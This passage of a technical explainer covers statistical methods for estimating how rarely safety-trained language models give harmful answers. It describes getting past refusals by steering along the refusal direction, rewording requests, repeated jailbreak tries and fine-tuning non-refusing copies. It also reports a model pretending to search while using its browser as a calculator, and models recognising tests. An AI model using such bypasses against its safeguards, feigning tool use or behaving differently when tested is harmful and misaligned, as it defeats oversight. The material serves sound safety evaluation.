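The same draws also show whether training removed the capability or only suppressed it. Adding up the weights of all answers, usable or not, gives the answer rate. Dividing the total weight of the usable recipes by the total weight of all answers gives the model's accuracy when it answers, which here is 60%, with a standard error of about three percentage points. Plain sampling would take 2.5 million completions to collect the same 250 answers. The unweighted share of usable recipes measures the proposal's accuracy, so the weights are essential whenever the two models answer differently.

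### Why uneven weights reduce the gain

In practice, a proposal's probabilities differ somewhat from the target's. A completion's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences multiply. Yang and colleagues warn that this can produce heavy-tailed weights, where a few are far larger than the rest.

To see how quickly the advantage disappears, suppose each recipe has 200 tokens, and the ratio between the two models' probabilities varies randomly at each token by some typical percentage, independently of the other tokens. The average weight of a recipe is still 2 × 10^-4, and the tester still draws 500 completions.

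| Typical variation per token | Relative error of the estimate | Plain samples needed for the same error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.6 million |
| 5% | 9% | 1.9 million |
| 10% | 22% | 350,000 |
| 15% | 77% | 28,000 |
| 20% | 450% | 840 |

With 20% variation, the 500 draws give an estimate only as precise as 840 plain samples would, even though 150 of the draws are recipes. A few extremely rare recipes account for most of the total weight, so most of the recipes drawn have weights far below the average. A typical run contains none of the rare ones and therefore gives an estimate that is too low.

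A proposal that produces more harmful completions can still give a noisier estimate if it produces them in very different proportions from the target, because the uneven weights can add more variance than the extra completions remove.

### Building a proposal by steering

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by removing part of the target model's activity along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Removing more makes the modified model answer more often, but also moves its probabilities further from the target's.

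Two refinements bring the proposal closer to the target. The first is to make the proposal's probabilities at each token a weighted average of the steered model's and the target's. If the target's share is α, the ratio of the target's probability to the proposal's can't exceed 1/α at any one token. These ratios multiply across tokens, so the guarantee is weak for long texts. With α = 0.5 and 200 tokens, the limit on a completion's weight is 2^200, or about 10^60.

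The second refinement is to switch back to the target after a set number of tokens. The proposal and target are then identical, so every further ratio is 1. With a switch after ten tokens and α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2^10, or about 1,000. Switching suits models in which refusal training mainly changed the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found in Llama and Gemma. The steered model helps avoid the likely refusal at the start, and the target generates the rest.

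This leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the steering, the share of the target in the mixture and the point of the switch. Angell and colleagues look for the combination closest to the ideal proposal Q*, as measured by the KL divergence:

KL(Q* ‖ Q) = Σ Q*(y) × log Q*(y) − Σ Q*(y) × log Q(y)

The first sum doesn't depend on the settings. Replacing Q*(y) in the second sum with P(y) × h(y) / p shows that the best settings are those that maximise

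Σ P(y) × h(y) × log Q(y)

This is again a sum over rare completions, so importance sampling can estimate it. The cross-entropy method draws completions using many random combinations of settings, weights them, and finds the combination that gives the harmful ones the highest average log-probability. It can compare every combination on the same set of completions, because each new proposal only has to score them.

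The method strongly penalises a proposal that gives a tiny probability to a harmful completion the target might produce, because the logarithm of a tiny number is a large negative number. But it can only penalise the proposal for completions that appeared among the draws. Yang and colleagues make the related criticism that the approach needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which may themselves be rare.

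Angell and colleagues chose the settings using 10% of the StrongREJECT requests and applied the same settings to all 313. This saves a lot of computation, but settings that work well on average may work poorly for some requests.

### How far the accuracy check reaches

To check the method, Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 proposal draws with estimates from 10,000 plain samples for each request. Most agreed closely. The researchers also report that 500 draws were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4, and that overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

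Similar tests covered two other behaviours, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (inventing facts). Each test used 20 ordinary questions that invited the behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for the rarer behaviour.

The check becomes much weaker as probabilities fall. The reference values come from 10,000 samples, so at a harm probability of 10^-4 they rest on about one harmful completion. Even at 10^-3, the 95% interval runs from 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3. (A footnote in the paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10^-4.)

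Angell and colleagues also excluded every request for which plain sampling found no harmful completions, which was 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. A better method is most needed for these requests. The exclusion also distorts the remaining reference values. A request with a true harm probability of 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful completion in 10,000 samples. If it does, the reference value is at least 10^-4, which is ten times the true probability.

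The smallest estimate in the paper, 5 × 10^-12 for a request to the model Phi-4, is therefore far too small for the check to confirm. Plain sampling would need about 600 billion completions for a 95% chance of seeing one such event. The estimate could be accurate, or it could be far too low because the draws missed the completions that contribute most to the probability. Knowing how evenly the weights were spread would help in judging this, but the paper doesn't report it.

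For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero. The true value can't be zero under the full softmax, so this result only means that no draw contributed measurably to the estimate. (Small changes in the wording of this request raised the estimates for all three models tested by many orders of magnitude.)

### Tests by other researchers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the steered estimator against a method of their own. They used requests from StrongREJECT and drew 1,024 completions from the proposal in each of five runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, they give these results for requests in three categories:

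| Category | Harm probability from plain sampling | Average steered estimate | Harmful share of proposal draws | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 5.9 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 1.0 |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted harmful completions that would give the same accuracy. In the third row, almost all the weight came from a single completion, and the estimate was more than twice the reference value.

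The fourth column suggests a reason for the errors. In two of the three categories, the proposal produced harmful completions less often than the target did, so it offered no advantage. An estimate from a plain sample of 1,024 completions would typically be within about 20% of the true value in the first two rows, while the averages of the steered estimates were off by 31% and 44%. Liu and colleagues ran the estimator as a competitor to their own method, and better settings might have improved it. Their method samples only from the target and generates extra continuations of promising partial completions. Its best version had errors of 14% to 26% on the same requests.

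Yang and colleagues offer better evidence about very small probabilities, because they tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to 10^-9. Their method creates the proposal by training the target's weights to increase a smooth score that stands in for the event, so it needs no examples of the event. During training, a penalty keeps the proposal close to the target, and this penalty grows when the effective sample size falls too low.

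The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training, for one group of events that depended on whether certain tokens appeared and had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. With GPT-2 Small, Yang and colleagues needed 128 draws per estimate after training. In 95% of repeated runs, the estimates for events with probabilities below 10^-7 were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. That is a wide margin, but plain sampling would need hundreds of millions of completions to see one event with a probability of 10^-8.

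The models had only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were defined precisely enough for a program to detect them. No one has tested whether the method is equally accurate for harmful answers from a large safety-trained model.

### Tilted distributions and Markov chains

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reach rare completions without building a proposal model. They give each completion a score, φ(y), and define a series of distributions that increasingly favour high scores:

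P_λ(y) = P(y) × exp( λ × φ(y) ) / Z(λ)

When λ is 0, this distribution is the same as the original model's. As λ grows, high-scoring completions become more common, but the original model's probabilities still determine the proportions among completions with the same score. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. Ideal reward training produces the same kind of distribution, with the reward as the score and 1/β in place of λ.

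No model generates text from P_λ directly, so Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each completion is a modified version of the one before. They repeat these steps:

1. Cut the current completion at a random point.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version if its score is at least as high. Otherwise, accept it with probability exp( λ × (new score − old score) ), and keep the old version if it fails.

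For example, with λ at 0.5, a new version that scores two points lower has a 37% chance of acceptance. In the long run, the completions in the chain follow P_λ. The researchers start with a small λ and raise it gradually, so each stage begins with completions close to those it needs.

The last step is to combine the samples from all values of λ and work back to the original probabilities. Each completion gets the weight

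w(y) = 1 / Σ [ αⱼ × exp( λⱼ × φ(y) ) / Z(λⱼ) ]

where αⱼ is the share of the samples that came from λⱼ. The model's own probability P(y) has cancelled, so the tester needs only the scores and the constants Z. These constants are unknown, but the pooled samples provide an equation for each one, and a computer can solve the equations together. The technique, known as MBAR, comes from computational chemistry.

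Dorman and colleagues tested this method on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They asked how often it would produce text that was very hard to read, as scored by a standard readability formula. They generated more than 400 million tokens with the Markov chains and about as many by plain sampling. The chains estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could.

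These estimates were less stable for the rarest text. Doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly 100%, although they were probably still the right order of magnitude. Chains that strongly favoured high scores also tended to get stuck in repetitive text. One completion was mostly the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the formula treats as one very long and difficult word.

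Refusal-trained models pose a harder problem. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that only labels completions as harmful or harmless gives the chain no intermediate scores to guide it. For the lasagne test, the tester could score each completion by how many of the recipe's ten choices it gets right, but all refusals would still score zero. The chain would have to cut a refusal near its beginning and generate a new opening that leads to a recipe. If the answer rate is 10^-4 and only one cut in 100 falls early enough, this takes about a million steps on average.

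Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own comparison, where the Markov chain method found none of the events with verified probabilities below about 10^-5. They attribute this to the method's small, local changes, which make it hard to reach isolated groups of completions.

### Detecting a failed estimate

The simplest check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, calculated from the weights of the harmful draws:

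effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 150 recipes have the same weight, the effective sample size is 150. If one has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 6, and that recipe accounts for 40% of the estimate. A tester should report both the effective sample size and the largest single share, and treat a run with an effective sample size of only a few as failed.

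A large effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because it is calculated only from the completions that the proposal produced. Suppose the target writes a recipe directly with probability 2 × 10^-5, and apologizes and then writes one with probability 4 × 10^-5. The proposal writes direct recipes half the time, but writes an apology followed by a recipe only once in a million draws. In 1,999 of every 2,000 runs of 500 draws, the tester would see only direct recipes, all with nearly equal weights, and report about 2 × 10^-5, a third of the true value. In the remaining run, a single apology with a weight of 40 would raise the estimate to 0.08. No individual run would be close to the true value, even though the average over all runs would be correct.

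Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a test with a small story-writing model. For an event with a probability of about 1.2 × 10^-5, the steered estimator had an average effective sample size of 747. But its estimates varied between runs by more than twice their average, and about a tenth of the runs estimated the probability as zero.

A proposal can also miss harmful completions if the tester changes the definition of harm after building the proposal. In another test with the same story model, Liu and colleagues reused completions drawn for one event to estimate the probability of broader events that included it. The steered estimate was within 3% for the original event but 58% too low for the broadest one. A tester who revises the judge or the threshold should therefore choose new settings and draw new completions.

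Two checks can help find missed completions. One is to repeat the estimate with different kinds of proposal, such as one made by steering and another by further training. If the estimates differ by more than their errors allow, at least one has missed some completions. The other is to keep increasing the number of draws and see whether the estimate rises in sudden jumps, which means it depends on rare completions with large weights.

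The weights of all completions, including refusals, should also average 1, because the target's probabilities add up to 1. An average far from 1 shows that the proposal covers the target badly or the calculation contains a mistake, such as scoring the two models under different decoding settings. But this check is too coarse to confirm a small estimate. In the example with the apologies, the missing recipes would change the average by only 0.00004.

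Dorman and colleagues ran several Markov chains for each λ and compared the variation between chains with the variation within them using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which is 1 when the chains agree. They discarded the samples for any λ where the statistic was 1.1 or higher. They also required neighbouring distributions to overlap by at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, since MBAR can't connect distributions that share almost no completions. But the chains can agree and still be wrong if they all miss the same group of completions.

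The most convincing check is to apply the whole method to events with known probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did. A tester could choose harmless events of varying rarity, ideally ones that also depend on getting past a refusal. Accurate estimates at 10^-4 would be weak evidence that an estimate of 10^-12 is accurate, because differences between the models may matter far more at 10^-12.

Limited access to a model can rule out these methods. Steering needs the model's weights, and every kind of importance sampling needs the probability the target model assigns to each completion, so neither works on a service that returns only text. The basic method of Dorman and colleagues needs only completions, but the service must let the tester write the start of a reply for the model to continue. Testing a similar open model instead would give an estimate for that model, which may have had different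 refusal training.

With full access, the tester can check the estimate one last way, because they already know the target's exact probability for every completion drawn from the proposal. Adding up these probabilities for all the different recipes found gives a lower bound on the harm probability that doesn't depend on the importance weights, and plain sampling gives an upper bound. If the recipes' probabilities add up to 10^-9 and 10,000 plain samples contain no recipe, the harm probability is at least 10^-9 and, with 95% confidence, at most 3 × 10^-4. An importance sampling estimate of 5 × 10^-12 for the same request would then be too low.

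## From one prompt to many: rare inputs and forecasts for deployment

A harm probability describes one request in one wording, but users send many requests and word them in many ways. Harmful answers can then be rare for two different reasons. A model might answer every request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, or it might answer one request in 10,000 harmfully every time and refuse all the others. The overall rate is the same in both cases:

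overall rate = Σ D(x) × p(x)

D(x) is the probability that a user sends prompt x, and p(x) is the harm probability for that prompt.

How a tester should search depends on whether the risk is spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. If every prompt has a 10^-4 probability of producing a harmful completion, then 30,000 completions of any one prompt have a 95% chance of including at least one that is harmful. If instead one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful completion, repeating the other prompts will never reveal it, and the tester needs 30,000 different prompts for the same 95% chance. A rare prompt can also show that training did not remove a capability. If one wording reliably gets a restaurant's lasagne recipe out of a model, the recipe is still in the model, even if the model refuses every other wording.

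### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues measured the effect of wording by having Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 ordinary rewrites of each request in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four requests about biosecurity, which left 309. The rewrites generally kept the meaning and used no jailbreak. The researchers then estimated the harm probability of each rewrite by importance sampling. They give these results for two requests picked at random:

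| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning people | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 1.5 × 10^-3 |
| Demeaning people | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 1.4 × 10^-3 |
| Demeaning people | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| Spreading xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |

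The largest jumps are uncertain because the smallest estimates for the original wordings may be far too low, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates is probably somewhat too high. But plain sampling from the rewrites with the highest estimates gave similar rates. In the last row, both numbers are large enough to check by plain sampling, and they differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

Rewording a request does not change the model's weights and, if the new wording contains no hints, adds no information. When rewording raises the answer rate from one in several million to one in four, the model must already have been able to write those answers. This is evidence that refusal training suppressed the capability rather than removing it, although these two requests require very little special knowledge. Testers can also save work by using a wording that the model often answers, since it gives them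 plenty of answers to check for accuracy.

Because wording matters, a model also has no single harm probability for a subject. Suppose users can ask for the lasagne recipe in 26 ways. One wording has a harm probability of 10^-2, and the other 25 have 10^-5. If users choose all the wordings equally often, the model gives out the recipe in about 4 of every 10,000 requests. If only one user in 1,000 chooses the risky wording, the rate falls to 2 in 100,000, and if half of them do, it rises to 5 in 1,000. The model is the same in all three cases, so an estimate of its tail is meaningful only for a specified distribution of prompts.

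### Estimating how rare a bad prompt is

If only a few prompts in a billion cause a behaviour, a tester who tries prompts at random will probably never see it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) use the term "low probability estimation" for the task of estimating how often a model's output has some rare yes-or-no property when inputs are drawn at random from a given distribution. They used greedy decoding, so each input had exactly one output and all the randomness came from the inputs.

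They studied three small language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight input distributions, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code. They tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be the model's most probable next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

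Two of their methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of completions. Both favour inputs that raise the target token's score. The simpler one treats each position in the input separately and makes a token more likely there if it tends to raise the score. The other considers the whole input, and draws inputs with probability proportional to

D(x) × exp( score(x) / T )

where T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. It uses a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

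The remaining two methods run the model on random inputs and extrapolate from its internal values, without searching for an input that causes the event. In quadratic logit decomposition, the tester records the final hidden state for each input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real hidden states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would make the target token the most probable. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent. The last method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates how often the gap would reach zero.

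Both forms of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The form of importance sampling that treats positions separately worked better in the smaller models, and the form that considers the whole input worked better in the larger ones.

Importance sampling still depends on finding inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that yields one chosen number isn't feasible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimated probability of 1 in 2^256. Extrapolation might similarly help estimate the probability of harmful behaviour that no search can trigger. So far, though, the evidence covers only single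 tokens and inputs made of independently chosen tokens, not cases such as a model giving a harmful recipe in reply to a normal request.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another approach, multilevel splitting, on the same models. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one case in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through eight thresholds, the final event has a probability of 10^-8, but each step only requires observing events that occur one time in ten.

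Their version works on hidden states:

1. Fit a distribution to the model's real hidden states and draw artificial ones from it.
2. Score each by how close the target token comes to being the most probable.
3. Discard the lowest scorers, copy the rest, and make small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy back below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the target token comes first, then multiply together the shares that passed each threshold.

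To compare methods, Parulekar and Liu also had to decide how to score a wrong estimate. Wu and Hilton had used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 under this rule, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero has no finite loss, and importance sampling often produced one. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the known true values, which a tester in practice wouldn't have. The rule that Parulekar and Liu devised remains finite at zero, and has a setting for how much more an underestimate costs than an overestimate.

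The ranking of the methods depended on this setting. When the penalties for underestimates and overestimates were roughly equal, splitting was the best method for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. A tester who would treat a low estimate as evidence of removal should penalize underestimates more heavily, since an estimate that is too low would lead to a false claim.

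One weakness of splitting is that the fitted distribution can include hidden states that no real text would produce. The comparison is also least reliable for the rarest events, because an event with a true probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

### Rare prompts for models behind a service

These methods need access to the model's internal values. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) adapts splitting to services that return only text. Its method, RARETRAP, creates each 40-token prompt by drawing 200 random numbers and converting them into tokens, using the numerical representations of tokens in a separate, openly available model. It sends each prompt to the tested model and measures how severe the behaviour is. It then keeps the numbers behind the tenth of prompts that produced the most severe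 behaviour, varies them slightly to create new prompts, and repeats the process.

The two tested behaviours were extreme repetition and replies of at least 20,000 tokens. On a shared set of prompts, the estimated probability of an overlong reply ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The estimate was about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the high reasoning setting, accessed through a commercial service. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to that model, so this estimate applies to the model and filter together.

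The results depended on which model supplied the token representations used to build the prompts. Nemotron Nano gave an overlong reply to 54.5% of prompts built from its own token representations, but to only 0.93% of those built from a small Qwen model's. Neither figure is more correct than the other, so Eshra and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a chosen reference distribution, not estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

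The method might be much less effective for harmful answers than for long or repetitive ones. Length and repetition increase gradually, so a prompt that produces a somewhat longer reply is a useful step towards one that produces an extremely long reply. If a judge scores every refusal as zero, there are no such steps, which is also a problem for the Markov chains of Dorman and colleagues. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed closely with plain sampling in four set-ups, but they make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

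### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of the next 100,000 will be. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10%, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a set of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance. But if none of the tested prompts exceeds 10%, the observed share at or below 10% is 1, and the formula gives a zero chance that any new prompt will exceed 10%, however many there are. The developer then has to extrapolate beyond the worst prompt in the test.

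Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to do this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define Q(n) as the harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds. They convert each prompt's harm probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores lie on a straight line when plotted against log n. This is equivalent to

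−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

with C and k constant. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose a test of 1,000 lasagne requests finds that one request in 100 has a harm probability above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above 10^-4. A tenfold increase in the number of requests has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase will do the same:

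| One request in | Harm probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^-6 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^-4 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 requests about each. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two safety-trained Claude models and their base models. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a log-normal distribution to all the test requests, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

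Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A single forecast is therefore a weak basis for a decision.

In this test, they also forecast only part of the harm probability. To save compute, they calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions for each substance, which leaves out every other wording. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 completions for each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a keyword. These forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst request would have a probability above one half. But a keyword can also appear in a wrong answer,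 so this experiment doesn't measure how often the model gave working instructions.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their estimates of the harm probability. They split their 7,725 rewrites at random and used 30% to forecast the worst harm probability among the other 70%. The forecasts were close at a range of thresholds. But this was an easy test, because practically every request had rewrites in both groups. With 25 rewrites of each request, the chance that all of a request's rewrites end up in the larger group is about one in 7,500. The experiment therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests. Testing forecasts for new requests would require splitting the rewrites by request.

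Under the straight-line assumption, the forecast probability for the worst prompt approaches 1 as n grows. This implies that some wording will eventually get the answer almost every time. If training had removed the restaurant's recipe from a model, no wording could do that unless it revealed the recipe, and the true curve would level off somewhere beyond the tested range.

### Replaying real conversations

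Forecasts of this kind also require test prompts that resemble what users will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses conversations from an existing product for this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Automatic judges then check the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, including forbidden content and deception about the use of tools. After the release, OpenAI runs the same judges on real traffic and compares the rates with those from the simulation.

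In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. When a behaviour's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only forbidden content. For that content, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

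Some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator, while pretending to search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The true figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, and much less to changes in what users asked. The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its advantage was mainly in those where the rate changed substantially.

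Real conversations are also useful because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. A refusal rate from a conventional test may therefore differ from the rate users experience.

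The method is of little use for very rare events. OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which would be importance sampling over prompts.

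Because the new model writes only one reply to each conversation, the simulation measures the average probability of harm but not how it varies between prompts. A rate of one in 100,000 could come from a few conversations that nearly always produce harmful replies or from a tiny risk in every conversation. Sampling each flagged conversation another hundred times would help tell these cases apart. It would also give the tester more answers to grade, which matters because a low rate in deployment is compatible with both suppression and removal.

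### Predicting success from more tries

Instead of more prompts, someone could make more attempts at the same ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that will succeed at least once in N tries, using a much smaller number of tries, n. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probabilities θ of different requests follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a height proportional to

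θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

A small α means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. The tester estimates α and β from the number of successes for each request.

A request with success probability θ fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

share of requests with no success in N tries ≈ C × N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. The requests that still haven't succeeded are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and the share of the Beta distribution in that range is proportional to (1/N)^α. If S(n) is the share that succeeded within n tries, C cancels and the forecast becomes

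S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 20% of requests succeed within 100 tries, and α is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 tries is

1 − 0.8 × (100/1,000)^0.3 = 1 − 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.60

or about 60%. (The formula assumes that n is large compared with β. With these numbers it isn't, and an exact calculation with the Beta distribution gives 53%.)

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of jailbreak, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate had an average error of 12.04 points. That method treats any request with no success in 100 tries as one that can never succeed, so its forecasts were usually too low.

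SABER makes the opposite assumption. A Beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so the forecast approaches 100% for every model as N grows. Sampling from the full softmax also guarantees eventual success, but it may take an impractical number of tries, whereas the Beta curve in the example predicts that 95% of requests will succeed within a million. SABER therefore assumes suppression without testing for it, because its forecast presupposes that the model can answer nearly every request and only does so rarely.

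Suppose that training removed the knowledge needed for 60% of the requests, and that the success probabilities of the other 40% follow a Beta distribution with the same α of 0.3. Half of these answerable requests succeed within 100 tries, which is again 20% of the total.

| Tries per request | All requests follow the Beta distribution | 60% of requests have lost the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
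| 1,000 | 60% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 35% |
| 1 million | 95% | 39% |

The shares are identical at 100 tries but differ widely at 1,000. A tester could fit both models to the first 100 tries and then run more to see which forecast holds. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β describe the chosen set of requests, and that extrapolations may fail for a different set. A good fit on requests that mostly need general knowledge would not justify expecting the same curve for requests that depend on a few specific facts.

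Even the shape of the curve can't show whether training removed the capability or only made it improbable. If the curve levels off at 40%, the remaining requests may have success probabilities of 10^-9, which no practical number of tries could distinguish from removal. If it keeps rising, the judge's false alarms may be the cause. The tester can check recorded successes against an answer key, but requests that never succeed leave no successes to check. For those, the tester has to make the model answer more often and see whether its answers are right.

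## Testing for retained capability by changing the model

Suppose a model would write the restaurant's lasagne recipe once in a billion tries. A tester who draws ten million completions has a 99% chance of seeing none, and a model that had lost the recipe would give the same result. Briefly training both models to stop refusing would reveal the difference, because the first would then write the restaurant's recipe and the second would make one up. Importance sampling might also detect such a rare recipe, but nobody has confirmed its accuracy at such small probabilities for harmful answers from large models. It is simpler to change the model so that it answers, and then count how often it is right.

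### A version that doesn't refuse

The tester makes a copy of the model that rarely refuses, asks it questions with known answers, and compares its accuracy with that of the base model and a comparison model. Because the copy answers nearly everything, a few hundred questions are enough. Developers can make such a copy by further training or by removing the refusal direction from the network's activity. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* uses the terms "railfree" and "helpful-only" for models that have no outside filters and no learned refusals. (SecureBio is a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology.)

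A test of whether refusal training removed a capability has to start from a copy of the weights after that training. A developer could also get a non-refusing model by skipping refusal training, but that model would keep the capability even if refusal training would have removed it.

Suppose the base model answers 70% of four-option questions about the recipe correctly and the comparison model 30%. The copy's accuracy then has these interpretations:

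| Accuracy of the non-refusing copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 70% | Refusal training only suppressed the answers |
| 45% | The model kept about 38% of its advantage, or the copy answers badly |
| 30% | Refusal training removed the knowledge, or the copy answers badly |

A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability, or that the method used to stop the refusals damaged the model, as some jailbreaks do. Testers can check for general damage by asking the original model and the modified copy the same harmless questions. They can also try the method on a model known to have a hidden capability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to show certain capabilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations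 often fully restored the hidden capabilities without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than the people testing it.

### Accuracy and compliance by model size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared released chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with non-refusing versions of the same models. They measured knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the proxy test for dangerous knowledge. They took as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C or D had the highest probability as its first token, which yields an answer even when a refusal is the most probable reply. To measure compliance, they sent each model 283 requests about biological weapons and had the StrongREJECT judge assess the replies.

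The table shows the effect of fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers:

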